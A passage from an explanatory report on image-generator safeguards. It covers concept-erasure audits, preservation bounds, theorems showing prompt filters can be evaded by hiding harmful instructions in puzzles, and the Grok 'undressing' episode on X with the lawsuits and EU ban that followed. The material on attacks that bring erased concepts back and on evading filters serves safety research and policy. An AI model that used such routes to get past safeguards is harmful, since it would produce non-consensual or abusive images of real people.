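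and the same has to hold with $W$ and $W'$ swapped. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit the difference between the two models. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, a result that has a 1% chance after retraining has at most a 1.65% chance after the adjustment.

To meet the definition, the method first estimates the retrained weights and then adds random noise to hide the remaining error. If the estimate is within distance $\Delta$ of the truth, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of at least

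$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, that is about 9.7 times $\Delta$. A large model has many weights to disturb, so a loose error bound can ruin it.

Earlier proofs mostly assumed a convex loss, which has no false minima. Deep networks don't have one. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption but need others, including a limit $C$ on the length of the weight vector and a limit $M$ on how quickly the loss changes its curvature. Their basic error bound is

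$$\Delta=\frac{2C(MC+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a stabilising term and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the loss's smallest curvature. For a deep network $\lambda_{\min}$ is usually negative, which makes the bound larger than $2C$. But two weight vectors of length at most $C$ can never be more than $2C$ apart. In that case, the theorem guarantees no more than a developer could get by leaving the weights alone and adding noise. The update may work much better in practice than its worst-case bound.

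Even a perfect certificate of this kind wouldn't show that a concept is gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him, because generators combine what they have learned from other pictures. Similarly, a model that had never seen a picture labelled as gore could still produce a gory image by combining surgery, blood and a street scene.

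Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. Removal works on separate items that someone can find in the training set, while a concept like Spiderman is spread over many items and has no clear boundary. Removing illegal pictures from the training data may still be necessary, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the model will generate.

### The effort it takes to bring a concept back

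Zhu's main proposal, least-action auditing, starts from the generator's own probability of drawing the concept. During denoising, the audit adds small pushes to the noise and looks for the smallest total push that makes the concept appear. If a model needs only a slight push after the concept has been erased, it was probably already close to drawing it.

In theory, the connection with probability is exact. Let $P$ describe the paths that the generator can take from noise to picture, and $Q^u$ the paths after adding pushes $u$. Let $E$ be the event that the concept appears. Then

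$$-\ln P(E)=\min_u \mathrm{KL}(Q^u\,\Vert\,P),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q^u\,\Vert\,P)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\int_0^T\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt\Bigr]$$

where the minimum covers all pushes that make the concept certain to appear. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and here it equals the average energy of the pushes. A concept with a probability of 5% would have a cost of 3.0, and one with a probability of 0.1% a cost of 6.9.

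The practical version gives only an estimate. A program searches for a low-effort set of pushes, and the concept counts as having returned when two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, both detect it. Zhu compared the effort required with the leakage that other detectors found in 1,500 new images. Across 18 combinations of concept and defence, the rank correlation was −0.76, so leakage was usually lower when the pushes required more effort.

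| Defence against nudity | Estimated cost | Counted leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4 |

The order is right, but the costs can't be read as probabilities. Taken literally, a cost of 75.5 would mean a chance of less than one in 10³², but ESD leaked nearly one time in ten. Zhu claims only that the ranks are meaningful.

The estimate also can't serve as a safety guarantee, because it may be higher than the true minimum cost. Any set of pushes that brings the concept back shows that the minimum cost is no higher than the cost of those pushes and so, in theory, that the probability is at least a certain size. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that a defence is weak, but a high one may only mean that the program missed an easier route. With more computing time, the estimates fell by roughly 40%, though the defences kept their order.

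When two defences against the same concept had different costs, the one with the higher cost leaked less in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of these were easy cases because they involved SLD, which leaves the concept in the model and has a cost near zero. Only the other seven compared methods that edit weights. The distance between the edited and original weights, which takes much less computation, ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly in a similar test. The cost is less reliable across different concepts, since UCE had a cost of 286 for petrol pumps and the edited model still drew them 26% of the time.

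The audit may be more valuable for repair. Zhu used the pushes and the leaked pictures to find the directions through which nudity returned in the UCE model, then erased those directions too. Leakage fell from 16.2% to none in 1,500 new images. A second detector, not used in the repair, flagged 0.1%. Erasing the same number of random directions left leakage at 1.4%. On a RECE model that still drew churches, the repair reduced leakage from 7.1% to 2.1% but noticeably changed unrelated pictures.

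A related technique might one day estimate the probability of failures too rare to count. In a small artificial diffusion model, Zhu used the pushes to make a rare event common, then corrected mathematically for their effect. The method estimated a probability of about three in a billion for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Nobody has yet shown that it gives accurate probabilities for a full-size image generator.

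### A bound on what should stay the same

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for the other half of the problem, damage to what the developer wants to keep. It protects whole regions of a layer's activations, whereas UCE protects a list of chosen embeddings.

The method collects activations for the unwanted concept and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile along each direction. These ranges form a box in which training may change the layer's response freely. A protected box lies on either side, where the response should hardly change.

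Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, gives the largest possible change in a protected box. Suppose an update adds 0.1 to one weight and subtracts 0.2 from another, and the protected box runs from 1 to 2 in the first direction and from 1 to 3 in the second. The output then changes by at least 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.5 and at most 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. In general, if $\ell$ and $u$ contain the lowest and highest changes for each output, the change $\Delta y$ at every point of the box satisfies

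$$\lVert\Delta y\rVert^2\le\lVert\ell\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The method penalises the right-hand side of the bound during training. A second theorem extends the bound beyond the protected boxes, where it weakens with distance from them. A third theorem shows that wider protected boxes leave less room for erasure.

Miksa and colleagues state that these results concern preservation and do not show whether the concept is gone. The distinction matters because, in their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordinary prompts brought nudity back only 3% of the time, but three kinds of attack succeeded in 14%, 17% and 38% of cases.

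The penalty also doesn't guarantee a small change in a finished model. The inequality holds for any update, so a developer can calculate the bound after training, but training only encourages the bound to be low. The theorems also cover the parts of the change along the concept's main directions in one layer, and other parts have their own penalties. The pictures did change in practice, with FID rising from 14.1 to 16.6 on Stable Diffusion and from 21.3 to 31.1 on Flux, although CLIPScore on Flux stayed almost the same.

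This bound probably gives the least protection to the harmless requests most at risk. If a request for a surgical picture produces activations much like those for gore, they may fall inside the box where training is allowed to change the response. The extended bound still applies there, but it is weaker than in a protected box if the surrounding margins are narrow.

### Limits that apply to every filter

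Some guarantees are impossible whatever the method. Let $H$ be the distribution of inputs from people with harmful purposes, and $B$ the distribution from everyone else. For any filter,

$$\Pr_H(\text{flag})-\Pr_B(\text{flag})\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_x\lvert H(x)-B(x)\rvert$$

The right-hand side is 0 if the two groups send the same inputs equally often and 1 if they never send the same input. If it is 0.4, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests has to flag at least half of the harmless ones. It is 0 for the identical requests for an open abdomen, so no filter that reads only the prompt can do better than chance on them.

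Filters can also fail when the two kinds of input do differ. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this for language models, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Their main theorem shows that there can be a model with a set of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The proof hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve and the filter doesn't.

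Other theorems cover slower filters when the model and the attacker share a secret or the model has a public key. Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't always help either. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety on their own.

The theorems show that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs behave in a contrived way. The proofs don't show that Stable Diffusion can solve hidden puzzles in its prompts. The main theorem may not apply to a service that screens prompts with a large language model and draws with a much smaller generator, because the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that a fast filter will work for any model behind it.

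Their result for output filters is closer to the problem of functional visual harm. For every model, they construct another whose answers are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. They note that this matters only where harm is difficult to judge, since a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to judge. Nudity in a finished picture is usually easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether a picture of a healed scar will support a false insurance claim, and the answer may depend on facts the picture doesn't show.

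Bogen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using cryptography. They argue that a technical safeguard would have to anticipate a potentially infinite number of situations to control what people do with a generator's pictures.

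## What do failures in public services and the EU ban demand of a safeguard?

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X could alter strangers' photographs by replying to a post with an instruction for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok would then publish the edited picture. According to The Independent, X offered the feature from 29 December, and users could remove clothes from people in real photos, put them in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions.

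Plain requests were often enough. The research group AI Forensics found that common words in users' prompts included "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing".

### How many images?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 9 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. Scaling up gives

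$$4.62\text{ million}\times\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

With a sample this large, sampling error would change the estimated total by only about 30,000 either way (at 95% confidence). Classification errors and the definition of "sexualised" affect the estimate far more.

The estimate for images of children is less certain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports 23,000, which corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.25% of the sample, about 50 of those 100 images would be false positives, so the estimate depends heavily on whether people checked the flagged images.

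The New York Times (2026) separately and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million over a slightly longer period, so the order of magnitude seems reliable. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, of about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single day. CCDH's average works out to about 11,400 an hour, but it covers more days and possibly a wider range of images.

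AI Forensics collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, without filtering for content. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. This is compatible with CCDH's much lower figure for children, because the 2% can include 18-year-olds and images that aren't sexualised. The collection also wasn't exhaustive, and four of its eight days fell before 29 December.

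None of these counts measures how many of the people pictured had consented to the images. The New York Times found influencers, musicians, actresses and apparently ordinary users among the women whose images Grok had altered.

### What the January restrictions changed

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. According to AI Forensics' update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, the share of such images on X had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, so much of the drop may have come before the technical restrictions took full effect.

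Under the new limits, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still drew them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Concept erasure often fails in a similar way, by suppressing the named concept but leaving closely related ones.

The restrictions on X also didn't cover Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics reported that people could still generate far more explicit material there than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding Grok images of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

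All the counts above cover pictures that Grok posted publicly on X. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of what people generate privately in an app, so the fall in the counts on X is weak evidence about the service as a whole.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X, SpaceX and xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes the claims, which the states have yet to prove.

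Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It says Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. It also alleges that limiting the feature to paying users "simply made that generation profitable", and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways around the remaining limits.

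SpaceXSI calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that neither it nor nonconsensual explicit images of real people have any place on X or in Grok. The company says that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened protections. It also says that it acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards, notifies law enforcement and works with the authorities.

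The two sides disagree about whether the images came from users abusing a reasonable product or from the product's design. Many requests were plainly worded, which fits the states' account better but doesn't establish what the companies knew or intended. Rankin notes that both suits draw heavily on investigative reporting. Internal logs could provide much more evidence, such as how many requests the filters blocked and how quickly staff responded to reports.

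The suits rely on consumer protection law. Virginia alleges, among other things, that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. It claims their January statements about edits of real people were "false, deceptive or misleading" because the standalone app and website still allowed such edits. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. A company that announces a safeguard may therefore need evidence that the announcement is true for each of its products.

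### Consent is not in the picture

Suppose a fitness instructor posts a photograph of herself and asks an image editor to show her in a bikini for an advert. A stranger then uploads the same photograph with the same prompt. The two edits could be identical, but she agreed to only the first. Whether the edit is harmful depends on who she is and what she agreed to, and these facts need not appear in the prompt or the image.

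No filter that reads only the photograph and the prompt can tell these two apart, as with the identical requests for an open abdomen. Erasing celebrities' names from the model wouldn't help either, because the photograph already shows what the woman looks like, and most victims aren't famous enough to be on any list of names to erase.

However, a service may have other evidence. X could tell which account had posted a photograph and which was asking for the edit. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts. Allowing only the original poster to request a revealing edit would have stopped many strangers with little computation. The rule would still miss many cases, because people also post photographs of others, and anyone can save a picture and upload it from their own account. It would have to apply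 only to revealing edits, since the 95% also includes harmless requests.

The information that identifies a person can also be outside the image. The EU ban protects identifiable people, and Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, explains that a name, a location or an online identifier can make someone identifiable, just as a face can. A nude picture with no visible face could therefore depict an identifiable person once someone adds her name in a caption.

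Without proof of consent, the simplest policy is to refuse every realistic nude edit of a person who might be real. Virginia says that most major developers designed their products to be unable to produce sexualised images. Refusing all such edits protects people who never agreed, but it also turns away adults who did.

### What the EU prohibits

The Grok episode helped change EU law. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January that the European Commission was considering a ban after the outcry, in *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had contained no such ban, and the Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

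*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate or manipulate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Intimate material means a realistic depiction of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit.

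The regulation's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, describe the limits of the ban on intimate material. The table applies these limits to pictures of an identifiable adult.

| Picture or edit | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude without the person's consent | Yes |
| The same nude with explicit consent | No |
| Realistic swimwear picture that exposes no intimate parts | No |
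| Cartoonish or physically impossible body | No |
| Existing nude with a new background or better contrast | No |
| Existing nude altered to expose more | Yes |
| Medical image for treating a patient who can't consent in an emergency | No |

The third row matters for the Grok episode because "minimal attire" and "sexualised" are broader categories than "intimate parts". Many of the pictures behind the headline figures would probably fall outside this ban, even if the women in them never agreed to the pictures. The full nudity that AI Forensics reported on Grok's own website would be much more likely to fall within it. Images of children come under the separate ban on child sexual abuse material, which relies on definitions in an earlier EU directive.

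Data protection authorities have described the problem more broadly, in terms that also cover images without nudity. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), 61 of them expressed concern about realistic images of identifiable people made without their knowledge and consent. That office, the British authority, also opened a formal investigation of X and xAI over Grok.

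### How the ban reaches a general image generator

A provider breaks the law by placing an image generator on the EU market if the system is intended to make the prohibited material, as with a "nudifier" app, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ability to draw a nude isn't enough to make a generator illegal, but a general image generator can fall under the second condition even if its developer never wanted it to produce the prohibited material.

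William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds the condition that the outcome must be reproducible "without significant technical modification". A user who types a new prompt clearly hasn't modified the system. It is harder to say whether downloading an open model and leaving out its safety checker, or adding a small adaptor file made by someone else, counts as significant modification. The recitals give no example of where the line falls, but they state that any correction must be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, including as open source.

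Businesses that use a generator break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental outputs don't count. The Act largely leaves private individuals to national criminal law.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. William Fry notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000, but an authority could also act to keep the app off the market.

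### What would show that a safeguard is adequate?

Recital 12 lists measures that could help, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. Using the same measures as competitors is therefore not enough if the material still gets through. William Fry thinks a provider would find it difficult to prove that its measures are adequate with contractual terms alone.

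The recital names no benchmark, number of test prompts or maximum failure rate. Its wording does suggest what a provider could measure.

| What the provider has to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Prohibited output isn't reproducible | Many attempts with different seeds and wordings, on every app, website and programming interface |
| Safeguards match the state of the art | The same requests sent to competing services |
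| The likelihood is low enough | Failure rates with confidence limits, before and after filtering |
| Foreseeable ways around the safeguards don't work | Attack tests with a stated number of queries, including uploaded photographs |
| The provider corrects misuse | Time from a report to a working fix, then a fresh test with new wordings |

The photographs could come from adult volunteers who agree to the test. The general benchmarks that researchers mostly use, such as I2P, take only text as input, so a good score on them would reveal little about an editing service.

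"Sufficiently reduce" is hard to judge without a number. If a service received three million requests for prohibited pictures and its safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, 3,000 would still succeed. At 99.99%, 300 would. To confirm the stricter rate with 95% confidence, the safeguards would have to block about 30,000 test requests in a row. A fixed percentage may also suit a small service better than one with X's audience, because the number of victims grows with the number of requests.

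Testing for child sexual abuse material can also be illegal if it involves generating the material. Under Recital 13, the ban shouldn't prevent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) where national law provides a defence for it, so a tester would still have to check each country's law. Where generation is illegal, screening a model's internal activations could help because it doesn't require making pictures.

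The recitals also don't require companies to avoid over-blocking. They state that the ban doesn't affect consensual nudes, virtual try-on tools, anatomical simulations and mammograms, and that it interferes with freedom of expression only as far as is justified, but this doesn't oblige anyone to provide such pictures. A company that faces a fine of €35 million for filtering too little, and none under this ban for filtering too much, has a reason to refuse doubtful requests. Regulators could discourage this by asking for the refusal rate on permitted requests as well as the failure rate on prohibited ones.

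European Commission guidelines may soon clarify some of these questions. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it has published a draft on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The standards in the draft could still change before the final version.

### Who will enforce it, and whose idea of "intimate"?

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps.

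Enforcement may be weaker than the word "ban" suggests. In June 2026, Soares reported that many national authorities lacked the legal powers needed to enforce it. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told her, "This is not a strict prohibition", because the law depends on a system's purpose and use rather than the technology.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that existing EU rules act too late and rely on victims to find and report the images. They also argue that the rules place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes search results that remained after the content was gone, and some may refer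 to pictures that never existed. The sites were actively hosting manipulated images of eight members, all women.

Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudifying tool beside a person's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A safeguard inside one generator would do little about a gateway site, because the site may not supply an AI system and its operator can link to another tool.

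Under recital 12, a system intended for intimate material needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, because victims shouldn't have to prove that they never gave it. A provider could check live that the user's face matches the photograph. But this would require collecting sensitive data, and a match would show that the person was present but not that they agreed freely.

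Critics also question the ban's list of body parts. Semenzin points to AI-generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some may experience as a serious violation even though they aren't sexually explicit. The ban's definition leaves such pictures out, and a nudity detector would pass them. Personal safety settings wouldn't solve this, because the standard that matters is that of the woman in the picture, who may have no account with the service and may not know that anyone has uploaded her photograph.
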